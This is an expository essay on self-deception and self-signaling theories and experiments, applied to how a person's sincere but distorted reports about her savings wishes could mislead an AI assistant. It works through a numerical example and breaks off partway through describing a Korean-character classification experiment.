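# Self-signaling and self-deception in what people tell an AI assistant they want

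## How people can misreport their own wishes without lying

Self-deception, on most accounts, is forming or keeping a false belief against the evidence one has because one would like it to be true. Self-signaling, a related behavior, is acting or speaking partly to get good news about one's own traits, when the act does nothing to improve them. Philosophers have written about self-deception since Aristotle, while the formal theory of self-signaling dates from the 1990s. Both matter to the design of AI assistants because an assistant that serves one person for years learns what that person wants largely from what they say, and people say false things about their own wishes without meaning to mislead anyone. Most of the evidence comes from economics and psychology, and very little from people talking to an assistant, so applying it to assistants is mostly inference.

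Ana takes home 3,000 euros a month, and her assistant moves a share of it into savings every payday. Two years ago she told it to save 20 percent, and now it asks her again. The Ana who answers is the *present self*, the Ana of two years ago is an *earlier self*, and the Ana who will one day live on the savings is a *later self*. Their wishes can differ, and the assistant has to weigh them against each other. It has the earlier self's instruction on file, but it depends heavily on the present self to learn both her own wishes and those of the later self, who can't be asked yet. A *report* is anything Ana tells the assistant about what she wanted, wants or will want.

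Products already do parts of this job. According to OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026), ChatGPT can read a linked bank account but not change it, and can store a savings goal as a "financial memory" for later conversations. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) describes OpenAI's Dots as always-on agents, which keep working toward a user's goals after the user closes the chat.

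### Three wrong answers

Suppose that what Ana wants at present, all things considered, is to save 10 percent.

She might lie to get the result she wants. If the assistant averages her new answer with her old one, an honest "10" gets her 15 percent, while "0" gets her the 10 percent she wants. Saying "0" would be a *strategic misreport*, a report she knows is false and makes to change what the assistant does. Economists have a large theory of rules under which people gain nothing from such lies. They assume the person knows the truth and is deciding whether to tell it.

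Ana might also make a simple mistake. She says "10 percent" and means 400 euros, because she is thinking of her gross pay of 4,000 euros, but the assistant applies the rate to her take-home pay and saves 300. She isn't attached to this error and will correct it as soon as she sees the amount.

Or she says "20 percent" and means it, because she thinks of herself as patient and 20 percent is what a patient person would say. But her bank record shows that in most months of the past year she moved half of the savings back into her current account before the month ended. If she is shown the record, she will have an explanation for each withdrawal (the car, then her sister's wedding). Her view of her own patience is part of her *self-image*, her beliefs about her own traits. It is also a *motivated belief*, one she holds partly because it is pleasant or useful.

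Convenient beliefs can push the number Ana gives up or down. "20 percent" is a *flattering report*, which makes her look better to herself than her wishes warrant. She could equally have said "nothing this year, I'll be earning more at forty and won't mind starting late", and believed it. That would be an *excusing report*, which makes what she wants now look justified. Excuses can also be about the past, as when she says she was never serious about the 20 percent. An assistant that lowered all her answers to correct only for vanity would make the excusing ones less accurate.

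### How Ana finds out what she wants

The psychologist Daryl Bem's self-perception theory helps explain how people can be sincerely wrong about their own wishes. It holds that, to the extent that inner cues are weak or ambiguous, people infer their attitudes and preferences from their own behavior and its circumstances, much as an onlooker would. *Identity as Self-Image* (Bénabou and Henkel, 2025) treats this theory as one foundation of the current economics of the subject. Someone with a toothache doesn't need to observe her own behavior to know she wants the pain to stop. Ana has much weaker inner cues about whether she prefers to save 10 or 20 percent for her life thirty years from now, so she infers that she is a saver from the fact that she packed her lunch all last month and chose the cheaper flat.

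Cognitive dissonance theory offers a rival explanation for such inferences. It holds that people dislike a mismatch between what they have done and what they think, and change what they think to get rid of it. The two theories often predict the same shift, but they differ on the effect of reminding people of their original attitude. Bem's theory predicts that a reminder will reduce the shift by giving people a firmer cue, while dissonance theory predicts that it will increase the shift by sharpening the mismatch. Greenwald (1975) reviewed the experiments meant to decide between the theories and judged that they could not. So it would be rash to assume that an assistant could steady Ana's answer by reminding her of the old 20 percent.

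Unlike Bem's honest onlooker, Ana has a stake in what she concludes about herself. Bénabou and Henkel define self-image as a person's probability distribution over a trait they do not know exactly. They argue that people want a favorable self-image because it is pleasant in itself, makes the future look brighter, can keep a weak-willed person at a task, and helps in persuading others. In their survey of the literature, these motives show up even in private decisions and anonymous questionnaires. Talking to a machine instead of a person would therefore probably not stop Ana from flattering herself, though this guess is based on examples of charitable gifts, investments and survey answers, not conversations with an AI.

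Answering a question is also behavior, and people can learn about themselves from it. When Ana hears herself say "20 percent", she gains new evidence that she is the sort of person who saves 20 percent, and she may have said it partly to get that evidence. This is called self-signaling. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010), in *Self-deception as self-signalling*, model it with an equation that adds the value of what an act causes to the pleasure or pain of what it reveals about the person.

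### Does some part of her know better?

In *Self-deception* (1979), Gur and Sackeim set four criteria that are each necessary and together sufficient for self-deception. The person holds two contradictory beliefs, holds them at the same time, is unaware of one of them, and has a motive for being unaware of it. To count as self-deceived, Ana would have to believe both that she is patient and that she is not, and be unaware of the second belief because she wants to think well of herself.

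In Gur and Sackeim's experiment, people listened to recorded fragments of speech and said who was speaking. Some failed to identify their own voice, yet showed the change in skin conductance that usually accompanies recognizing it. Gur and Sackeim interpreted the spoken answer as one belief and the skin response as a contrary belief. Mele (1997), in *Real self-deception*, objects that a bodily reaction to a sound may fall well short of belief. He also cites the psychologists Douglas and Gibbins, who found similar skin responses to the voices of acquaintances, so the response may show only that a voice is familiar. *Voice recognition and self-deception* (1985), a reply to Sackeim and Gur, likewise concludes that the data can be explained without self-deception.

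Mijović-Prelec and Prelec offer better evidence that a person can hold two contradictory beliefs at once. A stroke patient seemed to be unaware of details on his left. When no target was present, he hesitated before saying so. When there was a target on the left, he also said there was none, but he answered as quickly as he did when he detected targets on the right. This suggests that he had noticed the target and knew there was no point in searching further. However, this is one man with brain damage, and the speed of his answers does not show that a wish kept him from knowing, as Gur and Sackeim's fourth criterion requires.

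The two-belief definition rests on an analogy with deceiving someone else, where the liar believes one thing and the victim comes to believe the opposite. If the liar and the victim are the same person, two paradoxes follow. The *static paradox* is that believing something is true while also believing it is false seems impossible. The *dynamic paradox* is about how anyone could get into that state. A trick normally fails if the victim knows what the trickster is doing, and Ana would seem bound to know what she herself is doing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006, revised 2023), philosophers who keep the analogy usually avoid the paradoxes by dividing the mind, either into parts or over time.

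Mele gives up the analogy. To be deceived, in one ordinary sense, is simply to be mistaken, and he offers a set of conditions that suffice for entering self-deception in acquiring a belief:

1. The belief is false.
2. The person treats relevant data in a biased way because of what they want.
3. This treatment causes the belief, and not by some freak route.
4. The data they have at the time favor the opposite conclusion.

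This resolves the static paradox, because the person need never have held the true belief. Ana can come to believe she is patient without first believing she is not. She discounts each withdrawal as an exception. She may even count the withdrawals in her favor, since only a careful person would have had a reserve to draw on. She focuses on the packed lunches, and when she checks her savings, she asks for the total paid in but not the total taken out. Mele describes all four maneuvers (discounting contrary evidence, misreading it as support, selective attention, and selective evidence gathering) and notes that they can exploit biases that operate without any motive, such as the tendency to look for confirming instances.

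Mele's answer to the dynamic paradox is that people usually deceive themselves without intending to, so there is no plan for them to see through. He imagines Beth, a twelve-year-old whose father has died. She lingers over photographs of them playing together and turns away from memories of being left behind while he played ball with her brothers. In time she believes, falsely, that he cared for her most. She looked at the photographs on purpose, but not in order to deceive herself. Mele allows that deliberate self-deception is possible. In his example, Ike, a forgetful prankster, writes in his own diary that he was brilliant in class, then reads the entry weeks later and believes it. An assistant that stores a user's reports for years could serve as this kind of diary. But Mele thinks such cases are far from typical, and Ana's "20 percent" is surely closer to Beth's case.

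The biased treatment of evidence has good experimental support. In a study by Ziva Kunda that Mele draws on, 75 women and 86 men read an article alleging that caffeine exposed women to a breast disease. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the link less convincing than did women who consumed little or men, whom the article did not threaten. When the alleged hazard was modest, the heavy consumers were no more skeptical than the light ones. Mele also quotes a survey of a million high school seniors in which 70 percent put themselves above average in leadership and 2 percent below. This is weaker evidence because, as Mijović-Prelec and Prelec point out, even rational inference can sometimes produce such a pattern. Neither result is about wishes, so although it is plausible that people handle evidence about their own patience as Kunda's subjects handled evidence about caffeine, these results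 don't show it.

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec accept that motivated bias is real but doubt that it fully explains self-deception. They describe a doctoral student who had nothing to show for about six years of work and announced that she would finish her dissertation within the year. When a friend said she never would, she threw her drink in his face. They ask why, if she merely held a biased belief, the remark upset her. They add that self-deception can fail, so that a person says the words without feeling them, whereas a bias that leaves belief unchanged is not a bias. They therefore distinguish *deep belief*, which drives action, from *stated belief*, which a person expresses, and *experienced belief*, which the person feels after expressing it. In their account, one mechanism selects what to say and another draws conclusions from what was said.

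Mele has a partial reply about the sherry. A person can believe something while suspecting that it is false, and the suspicion may be enough to make them touchy. In 2012 he added to his conditions that the person consciously believes there is a significant chance of being wrong, and that they mistake their biased reasoning for properly conducted critical thought. He also answers the complaint that people want many things to be true but deceive themselves about only some of them. He says it depends on how bad a mistake would be for them. An author who dreads submitting an unfinished paper will check whether it is finished, but may later decide that the referees were wrong without checking as carefully. By the same reasoning, Ana should judge accurately whether she can pay this month's rent, and much less accurately how her later self will feel.

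The experiments do not settle which account is right, and *Self-Deception Beyond Speculation*, a review of the empirical work, criticizes a substantial part of the literature as speculative. The answer affects how an assistant could help. If Gur and Sackeim's definition fits Ana, she holds an accurate belief about her patience, and a well-chosen question might bring it out. If Mele is right, she may have no such belief, and the assistant would have to work from the bank record that she has misread.

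### What "non-strategic" means

On either account, Ana is not trying to get anything out of the assistant by saying "20 percent". A *non-strategic distortion* is a systematic error in what a person reports, made without the aim of changing what the assistant does. Her one-off slip about gross pay doesn't count because it isn't systematic. A consistent bias from vivid memories, such as the memory of one ruinous car repair, does count, even though it doesn't come from a wish.

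The word "strategic" is easy to misunderstand here, because Mele himself grants that self-deception is typically strategic in the broad sense that people control which data reach them or distort the data they have. And if Mijović-Prelec and Prelec are right, part of Ana's mind chooses her words for their effect on another part. But her report still isn't strategic in the sense that matters here, because the steering is aimed at her own beliefs rather than the assistant's.

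One rough test is to imagine that Ana knows the assistant will ignore her and save 15 percent whatever she says. She would then have no reason to tell the lie, but she would still have a reason to give the flattering "20 percent", which may even come more easily because she will not have to live on what is left. The test works less well for excuses, since she has less to excuse if the spending is out of her hands. "I won't mind later" is non-strategic because she believes it and because it serves to quiet her conscience rather than to win over the assistant.

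The biologist Robert Trivers proposed that self-deception evolved because people who believe their own falsehoods do not show the signs of lying. Bénabou and Henkel also list persuading others as one use of a good self-image. A person might therefore hold a sincere belief because of its effect on listeners. Trivers's proposal is about why the capacity for self-deception evolved, not what Ana wants this payday, so it does not by itself make her report strategic. But if her sincere beliefs about herself changed whenever the assistant's rule began to reward a different answer, it would be wrong to call them non-strategic, even though she would still not be lying.

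## A model of statements as evidence about oneself

If Ana says "20 percent" partly to think well of herself, she may have to give something up for it, because the assistant will act on her answer. In 1995 Ronit Bodner and Drazen Prelec proposed a model that weighs this kind of pleasure against what the person gives up for it. In *Self-signaling and self-control*, Prelec and Bodner (2003) apply it to a puzzle about willpower: people diet and vote even though one salad makes nobody slim and one vote decides no major election. They argue that much of the reward lies in what the act reveals about the person, and that this reward can be large even when the act is trivial. Someone who takes a dollar from the collection plate while nobody is looking learns that they are a thief, just as they would if they took the whole plate.

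### The self-signaling equation

The model is about a trait that matters to a person, that introspection cannot reach, and that the person's choices may reveal. The Greek letter θ (theta) stands for the trait, which for Ana is patience, and θ° stands for its actual level. Ana does not know θ°. Her self-image, p(θ), gives each possible level a probability. When she chooses an action x, such as an answer to the assistant, she treats the choice as evidence and revises her self-image to p(θ|x), the probability of θ given x. The total value to her of choosing x is

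V(x, θ°) = u(x, θ°) + λ Σ v(θ) p(θ|x)

The first term, u(x, θ°), is *outcome utility*, the value of what x brings about for someone with her actual patience. It would be the same if somebody else had made the choice for her. In the second term, v(θ) is the pleasure or pain she would feel on learning for certain that her patience is θ. The sign Σ means that we multiply v(θ) for each possible level of patience by the probability of that level and add up the results. This sum is the *diagnostic utility* of x, and λ (lambda) is its weight in her choice. If λ is zero, she cares only about outcomes.

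Strictly, diagnostic utility is the value of the new self-image minus the value of the old one. The old value is the same whatever she chooses, so leaving it out does not affect the choice.

Her actual patience, θ°, appears only in the first term. It determines which savings plan suits her, but the news she gets depends only on her answer, so an impatient Ana who says what a patient Ana would say gets the same good news. Prelec and Bodner argue that a trait she doesn't know can still influence her choice because the "gut" knows θ and the conscious mind does not. They compare this to the way people can't work out how long they will keep a hand in cold water by imagining it.

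### Two ways of reading one's own words

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec match terms in the equation to the three levels of belief they found in the student with the unfinished dissertation. Deep belief corresponds to θ°, stated belief to x, and experienced belief to p(θ|x). A person attempts self-deception by choosing an x that does not maximize outcome utility, and the attempt succeeds to the extent that it changes the person's self-image. The three levels remove the static paradox because the contradictory beliefs are held at different levels.

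The dynamic paradox was that Ana seemed bound to see through her own trick. Whether she does depends on how she derives p(θ|x) from her answer, and the model allows two rules for doing this.

Under *face-value interpretation*, she assumes that she chose x for its outcome alone. Formally, she assigns positive probability to a level of patience only if x maximizes u for someone with that level. She is unaware that the wish for good news influenced her choice, and the good news seems to her a by-product of an honest answer.

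Under *rational interpretation* she knows about the wish and allows for it, as she would when judging a stranger's good deeds. She gives a level of patience a positive probability only if x maximizes the whole of V for someone with that level. Prelec and Bodner's example is a person who gives 25 cents to the poor and is tempted to feel generous. If that feeling alone is worth more than 25 cents, someone who cared nothing for the poor would also have given the money, so the gift doesn't show that the person cares about them.

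### Ana says 30 percent

An invented example shows how much the two rules can differ. Suppose a plan to save 30 percent suits Ana if she is patient, and a plan to save 10 percent suits her if she is impatient. She consciously believes that she is equally likely to be either. She can say "save 30%" or "save 10%", and k is the chance that her report decides the plan. She loses 6 if the plan does not suit her, so a misleading report has an expected loss of 6k. Being sure she is patient is worth 10 to her, being sure she is impatient is worth 0, and λ is 1.

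Suppose Ana takes her own answer at face value, concluding that she is patient if she says "30%" and impatient if she says "10%". If she is patient, she says "30%", which is both true and pleasant. If she is impatient, she still says "30%", because she gains 10 from the good news and loses at most 6 from an unsuitable plan. Everyone who says "30%" is then certain that she is patient, but half of them are wrong.

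Rational interpretation is harder to work out because the meaning of "30%" and who says it depend on each other. We need an equilibrium, a stable pattern in which no version of Ana would do better with the other answer and each answer's meaning matches the versions of her who give it. Let k be 1, so that her report always decides the plan.

Neither full honesty nor full imitation is stable. If only patient Anas said "30%", the answer would prove patience, and an impatient Ana could gain 10 and lose only 6 by giving it. If every Ana said "30%", the answer would leave her with a half chance of being patient, which is worth only 5. An impatient Ana would still lose 6 by giving it, so she would do better to say "10%".

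In the stable pattern, only some impatient Anas say "30%". Let q be the share who do, or equivalently the chance that one impatient Ana does. By Bayes' rule, the probability that someone who says "30%" is patient is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5q), or 1 / (1 + q). An impatient Ana is indifferent between the two answers when 10 times this probability equals 6, so the probability must be 60 percent and q must be two thirds.

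Now let k be 0.5, so the expected loss from an unsuitable report falls to 3. Full imitation becomes stable, because a half chance of being patient is worth 5, which is more than the loss. All the Anas say "30%", so the answer carries no information.

| How Ana reads her answer | k | Impatient Anas who say "30%" | Her belief in her patience after "30%" | Actual share of patient Anas among those who say "30%" |
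|---|---|---|---|---|
| At face value | 1 or 0.5 | all | 100% | 50% |
| Rationally | 1 | two thirds | 60% | 60% |
| Rationally | 0.5 | all | 50% | 50% |

Imitation becomes total once λ exceeds twice the loss from the unsuitable report divided by the value of the good news. The factor of two arises because an answer that everyone gives leaves the odds even, and even odds of good news are worth half as much as certainty. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec derive the same threshold, 2c/a, for a laboratory task in which c is the pay for classifying a sign correctly and a is the pay for having guessed it in advance.

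The wish for good news does not always distort a choice. *Decision Analysis from a Neo-Calvinist Point of View* (Prelec, 2011) gives the example of a smoker deciding whether to have one more cigarette. Learning that he will never smoke again would be worth 2 to him. The cigarette is worth 1 to him if he believes deep down that he will quit, and 3 if he believes deep down that he never will. He therefore smokes it only if he expects deep down to go on smoking, so his choice shows what he believes. Ana's answer would be as reliable if an unsuitable plan left her worse off by more than 10. But people usually give up less by saying something than by forgoing a cigarette, and Prelec concludes that a smoker's spoken intention to stop cannot be trusted.

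### Why discounting one's own praise doesn't end the habit

A person can keep flattering herself even when she sees through it. If k is 0.5 and Ana interprets her own statements rationally, she gains no confidence from saying "30%", and if she is impatient she still loses 3 by saying it. She keeps saying it because if she said "10%", she would believe it.

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec illustrate this with the dissertation. Saying "I will finish on schedule" reassures the student very little, since she would say it in any case, whereas saying "I will not finish on schedule" would be clear evidence that she won't. She has to make the hopeful statement to avoid making the other one, but this only keeps the question open. They compare this to political correctness, where people conform to an official belief that few may hold, and they suspect that the remaining doubt makes self-deceived people touchy.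 On this reading, the student threw her sherry because her friend had said aloud the sentence she was avoiding.

Prelec finds the same logic in Max Weber's account of Calvinism. Calvinists believed that God had decided before their birth whether they would be saved, and that good deeds could not change that decision. Weber argued that they worked hard at virtue anyway, because good works were a means of "getting rid of the fear of damnation".

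The argument depends on an assumption about how Ana would interpret an answer that nobody gives. If every Ana says "30%", she has never seen what kind of person says "10%", so Bayes' rule can't determine what that answer would imply about her. Prelec borrows a rule from the theory of signaling between people, which attributes an unused statement to whoever would lose least by making it. With k at 0.5, a patient Ana would lose 6 more than an impatient one by switching to "10%", so "10%" points to impatience. The rule seems natural, and it is needed to exclude a second stable pattern in which every Ana says "10%" because she would take "30%" as a sign of impatience.

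Good conduct also becomes less rewarding as it becomes more expected. Prelec and Bodner imagine Tom, who is tempted by casual sex but does not want to be the sort of man who enjoys it. He can't tell how much of the temptation comes from his own appetite and how much from this particular occasion. If he would almost always give in, resisting is very good news about himself, and he learns little by giving in. If he would almost always resist, he learns little by resisting, but a single lapse is strong evidence that he is the sort of man he doesn't want to be. Prelec and Bodner think this could contribute to compulsion. Someone who washes their hands repeatedly never becomes sure that their hands are clean, but keeps washing because stopping would make them sure that their hands were dirty.

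A person who draws rational conclusions from her own statements cannot improve her self-image on average. In the example with k at 1, five in six Anas say "30%" and become 60 percent sure that they are patient, while the sixth says "10%" and becomes certain that she is impatient. Their average confidence that they are patient is 50 percent, the same as before they answered. Patient Anas end up with a worse self-image because some impatient Anas also say "30%", which would otherwise have proved patience.

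They may respond by going further. Suppose that Ana can also say "save 50%", and that with k at 1 this plan would lower a patient Ana's utility by 3 and an impatient Ana's by 12. No impatient Ana will say it, because believing she is patient would add only 10. A patient Ana who says it becomes certain of her patience and ends up with 7, more than the 6 she gets from "30%". So she says "50%" although she wants to save 30%. An assistant could then distinguish patient Anas from impatient ones perfectly and would still be wrong to save 50%. Prelec and Bodner expect rational self-signalers to drift in this way toward perfection, and toward rules with "always" and "never".

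Prelec thinks that people may be more like the credulous Ana, who follows the face-value rule, than the suspicious one. Prelec and Bodner note that this would explain why people tend to think too highly of themselves. According to Bénabou and Henkel, there is good evidence that people are at least partly naive. People who remember feedback selectively end up with inflated beliefs about their intelligence, and people who hide behind transparent excuses feel less responsible for the selfish results.

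A little naivety changes the outcome of the example. Suppose Ana's experienced belief is an average of the two readings. With k at 1 and every Ana saying "30%", the probability that she is patient is 100 percent on the face-value reading and 50 percent on the rational reading. If the face-value reading has a weight of one fifth, the average is 60 percent. That belief is worth 6 to an impatient Ana, which equals what she loses by saying "30%". With any greater weight, all the impatient Anas say "30%" even though their report always decides the plan.

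### Excuses

So far Ana has wanted to believe something about her patience. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec extend the model to beliefs about events, such as a husband's belief that his wife is not having an affair. He has noticed some awkward evidence but is unsure what he makes of it. His own reading of the evidence becomes the hidden trait, so that θ is now the probability he deep down gives to each event. Outcome utility u(x, θ) becomes an average over the events, weighted by those probabilities, and the same u takes the place of v:

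V(x, θ°) = u(x, θ°) + λ Σ u(x, θ) p(θ|x)

The person counts the expected outcome twice, once based on what they expect deep down and once based on what their choice suggests they expect.

This version suits reports that serve as excuses. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Ana can either start saving now, which is worth 0, or tell the assistant to wait until she is forty. Waiting is worth 4 if her later self will not mind and minus 4 if her later self will mind. Let θ be the probability that Ana, deep down, assigns to her later self not minding. Before she answers, every value of θ from 0 to 1 seems equally likely to her. If she cared only about outcomes, she would wait when θ° was above one half.

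Now suppose λ is 1 and Ana takes her own choice at face value. If she chooses to wait, she infers that θ is above one half, which makes it three quarters on average, and at three quarters waiting looks worth 2. This extra 2 makes her wait whenever θ° is above one quarter. So if Ana deep down gives her later self a 30 percent chance of not minding, she will tell the assistant to wait and come away 75 percent sure that it's fine. Her evidence about her later self is that her present self decided to spend. If she reads her choice rationally, the excuse is weaker but still there, since she waits only when θ° is above one third and comes away two thirds sure.

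Delay makes both flattery and excuses easier. Prelec and Bodner point out that a resolution brings diagnostic utility at once, while the loss of outcome utility comes later, when the person has to carry it out. If Ana is choosing a plan that starts next year, and gives next year's losses half their weight, she is in the same position as when k was 0.5. Promises that may never have to be kept have a similar effect. In experiments by Bodner, people who thought themselves insufficiently altruistic pledged relatively more to charity when they were unlikely to have to pay. An assistant that gave Ana's statements less influence over the plan would likewise reduce the outcome utility she loses by flattering or excusing herself.

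### When a later self has forgotten why

In Bodner and Prelec's model, Ana learns about herself from her statement as she makes it, so one part of her has to be ignorant of something that another part knows at that moment. *Willpower and Personal Rules* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2004) replaces this split with forgetting over time. A person knows her motive when she acts, but later she remembers only the act and has to infer the motive from it.

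Bénabou and Tirole give several reasons why people forget their motives. People who have calmed down are bad at recalling how strong a craving or a pain was. They also have an incentive to forget that they were weak, and no evidence contradicts them if they do, because feelings don't leave a record as deeds often do. The model requires some forgetting of this kind. As Bénabou and Henkel put it, if the later self had full access to what the earlier self knew, she would learn nothing from the act, and the earlier self would have no reason to choose it for its effect on her.

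The model has two periods. In each, a person first decides whether to try to resist a temptation. If she tries, she meets the craving and either holds out or gives in. She may be strong-willed or weak-willed, and she knows which only while the craving lasts. In the second period, a strong-willed person holds out and a weak-willed one gives in, so trying is worthwhile only if she is confident enough that she is strong-willed. This gives a weak-willed person a reason to hold out in the first period, so that her later self sees that she did and tries again.

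She can't do so every time, because then a clean record would not be evidence of a strong will. Suppose the later self will try only if she is at least 60 percent sure of being strong, and the odds were even at first. By the same arithmetic as for Ana's "30%", a clean record is convincing only if at most two thirds of weak-willed people have one. If people remember every lapse, two thirds of the weak-willed hold out. If they forget half of their lapses, only one third hold out, because another third gave in but forgot it and so also believe their record is clean. So in this model a better memory for lapses produces more self-control, and Bénabou and Tirole accordingly count keeping a record of one's behavior among the strategies for better self-regulation.

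An assistant that stores Ana's answers without their circumstances could mislead her as the prankster's diary misled him in Mele's example, even if she never planned to deceive herself. If she says "30%" today, while enthusiastic about a New Year's resolution, and the assistant reads it back to her in two years, she may have forgotten the enthusiasm that would have led her to discount it.

The good news also serves a different purpose in each version. In Bodner and Prelec's model, Ana enjoys it, and it need have no other effect. Bénabou and Tirole concentrate on a case in which trying and failing is better than not trying, so a weak-willed person gains if her later self overrates her willpower. In that case, an inflated "30%" might help Ana save more than she would if she knew herself better, and an assistant that corrected her could do harm.

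But Bénabou and Tirole show that fear of looking weak to oneself can also produce miserliness and overwork. In their later model, from 2011, which Bénabou and Henkel summarize, belief and investment reinforce each other. The more Ana has saved, the more she benefits from believing she is a saver, and the more firmly she believes it, the more she saves. Over a lifetime, this can leave a person worse off.

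### A postulated interpreter and an unobserved weight

In Mijović-Prelec and Prelec's model, a module called the *actor* selects what to say, and another called the *interpreter* infers a motive from it and grades that motive. The actor tries to get a better grade than it deserves, while the interpreter has no preferences of its own and only tries to grade correctly. Nobody has observed these modules, which Mijović-Prelec and Prelec themselves call "necessarily speculative." They also admit that the equations would fit equally well if one person were deceiving another, so a good fit to behavior cannot show that the mind divides in this way.

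Their defense is that such a division would be useful. Success in a long project depends on persistence, which neither the world nor the work rewards on most days, so people have to reward themselves. An interpreter that sees only deeds is harder to fool than one that also sees intentions, since almost everyone means well. This is a reason such a mind might have evolved, but not evidence that it did. The forgetting version is a better reply because it produces much the same behavior without any modules. But it does not explain the pleasure Ana feels while she is still speaking, before she has had time to forget anything, so that case still requires assuming some barrier inside the mind.

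Bovens, in *A Response to Prelec*, asks whether it can be rational to act for the sake of news. He compares the model to a garden in California, where rain is common in winter and people use their sprinklers mostly in summer. If you see a sprinkler on, you infer that it is summer, and the chance that a bush will get enough water to flower is one in six. If you see it off, the chance is five in six. If you turn the sprinkler on yourself, you raise the chance by one sixth in any season. Diagnostic utility corresponds to seeing the sprinkler on and outcome utility to turning it on, and someone who wants the bush to flower should turn it on. By the same reasoning, Ana should give the answer that gets her the plan she wants.

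Bovens does not count this against the model because he takes it as a description of what people do. He adds that if people do draw conclusions about themselves from their acts, their peace of mind is an effect of the act like any other, and a rational person may take it into account. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec also deny that their agent judges acts purely as news. That would be *evidential decision theory*, whose formula does not include θ°, whereas in theirs the person's actual beliefs still affect the choice.

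A more practical difficulty is that nobody can observe the weight λ. In the example with k at 1, five in six of the Anas say "30%". An outsider would hear the same answers if five in six were patient and none cared about her self-image. Someone who could choose λ after hearing the answers could explain almost any set of them.

An experimenter can answer this objection by varying how much people lose by giving a flattering answer. If λ is zero, people like Ana who answer honestly at one level of loss will answer honestly at another. If λ is positive, fewer of them should flatter themselves as the loss grows. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec tested a prediction of this kind with cash prizes.

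Dubé, Luo and Fang (2015), in *Self-Signaling and Prosocial Behavior*, estimated the size of the effect in a field experiment with consumers. They offered a product with a charitable donation attached and varied both the donation and the price discount. Consumers said they felt less good about themselves when a large donation came with a large discount, as one would expect if a bargain is poor evidence of generosity. In the paper's published version, statistical tests reject the hypothesis of no self-signaling, and models without it fit the data less well. The estimates imply that people responded to the donations mainly for their self-image and much less out of altruism.

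So an experimenter who controls the prices can estimate the weight from behavior. But this estimate is for shoppers deciding whether to buy something, not for people telling an assistant how much to save. To find Ana's λ, someone would have to change what she gives up by giving each answer and see whether her answers change.

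## Experiments on acting to convince oneself

If people act partly to get good news about themselves, they should act differently when an experimenter changes what they think an act reveals about them without changing its effects. Quattrone and Tversky (1984) tested this with a chest of cold water in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, and their subjects' behavior is the standard case for the self-signaling equation.

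### Cold water and a healthy heart

Thirty-eight undergraduates each held a forearm in circulating cold water until they could no longer bear it. They were then told, falsely, that some people are born with a heart condition that makes life shorter and less pleasant, and that the way exercise changes a person's tolerance for cold shows whether they have it. Some were told that a bad heart raises tolerance after exercise, and others that a bad heart lowers it. After a minute on an exercise bicycle, they all put an arm back in the water.

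Most participants changed how long they held out, in the direction they believed to be a sign of a healthy heart. Exercise alone can't explain this, because it would have moved both groups the same way. Leaving an arm in the water for longer also couldn't improve anyone's heart. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec describe the participants as "cheating on their own diagnosis."

Afterwards, most of the students denied having tried to change their tolerance. A sizable minority admitted it, and those who did were pessimistic about their hearts. This is roughly what the two rules of interpretation predict. People who took their own performance at face value were reassured by it, while those who recognized that they were trying to change it were not. However, the questions came at the end, so students who already feared that their hearts were unhealthy may also have been more willing to admit that they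 had tried.

Quattrone and Tversky concluded that many of the deniers believed they had not tried but also unconsciously believed that they had, which would satisfy Gur and Sackeim's definition of self-deception. Mele accepts that the deniers tried and that most of them were sincere, but he sees no need to suppose that they unconsciously believed they had tried. Wanting to be healthy and thinking that a longer time in the water would be a good sign is enough to motivate someone to keep her arm there. He compares her to a woman who enrolls in law school to win her parents' love and sincerely thinks that she only wants to be a lawyer. The deniers also had a ready reason to think they hadn't tried, since most people think that they can't control their pain threshold.

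Mijović-Prelec and Prelec reply that a wish would have to do a lot for this to be true. Whatever changed a student's tolerance had to register how long she would naturally have lasted in order to make her last longer or stop sooner. Kunda's coffee drinkers only had to misjudge an article they were given, whereas these students produced the misleading evidence themselves. But a process can register something without the person believing it, so the experiment shows that people produce favorable evidence about themselves and leaves open what they know while they are doing it.

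In Quattrone and Tversky's second experiment, 315 undergraduates read one of two theories about which voters decide the margin of victory in an election. Under the first theory, a student who voted could imagine that like-minded people would vote too. Under the second, the student's own vote was no sign of how the election would go. A single vote had the same effect on the result under both theories, but students who read the first were more likely to say they would vote. The good news here was about the election rather than the students themselves. The students also only stated an intention, which brings the experiment closer to Ana's case, since she too tells her assistant what she intends to do.

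Mijović-Prelec and Prelec cite other studies in which people adjusted their answers to a personality questionnaire to get a profile associated with a good outcome. Of all the evidence on self-signaling, these answers are perhaps the most similar to what people tell an AI assistant, because they are self-descriptions and easy to change.

### Denied effort and vague feedback

Fernbach, Hagmayer and Sloman (2014), in *Effort denial in self-deception*, looked more closely at the denials and proposed that people are unsure how much of an act they chose and how much came from causes outside their control, so they can give more weight to whichever explanation suits them. For example, someone who holds out longer in a pain test can attribute this to her body.

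In Fernbach and colleagues' first experiment, women were told that their pain tolerance was a sign of how good their skin would be in the future. Their tolerance changed in the flattering direction, but their ratings of their own effort shifted in the opposite direction. The researchers found the same pattern in people who believed that their performance in a search for hidden pictures showed how much self-control they had. If Ana is like these people, she will sincerely deny trying to look patient, and the assistant will learn little from her denial.

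People seem to need some leeway to convince themselves through their actions. Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010), in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, asked people to track dots as quickly as they could, and told them that speed was a sign of either high or low intelligence. In four experiments, people shifted their speed in the flattering direction only when the feedback on it was vague rather than exact. Von Hippel, Shakarchi and Lakin, in *Self-Serving Bias and Self-Deception*, found that people who played down a task they had failed, compared with one at which they had succeeded, also cheated on math problems, but only when they could excuse the cheating as unintentional. By analogy, Ana should find it easier to flatter herself about being "good with money" than about last month's balance, though neither paper studied savings.

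### Guessing the gender of Korean characters

In experiments on self-deception, people rarely lose anything by deceiving themselves. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec designed one in which they would, modeled on the student with the unfinished dissertation. They wanted participants to have a large, distant goal and to judge small, ambiguous signs of progress for themselves. Judging too favorably would leave participants worse off, which they would discover only at the end, and optimism would not help them reach the goal.

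Eighty-five Princeton students who were unfamiliar with Korean script classified 100 Korean characters as more "male-like" or more "female-like" and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. An answer counted as correct if it matched what most people in an earlier group had said. Students earned 2 cents for each correct answer but received no feedback. People tended to agree that, for example, characters with circles in them looked female, so the task was less arbitrary than it sounds.

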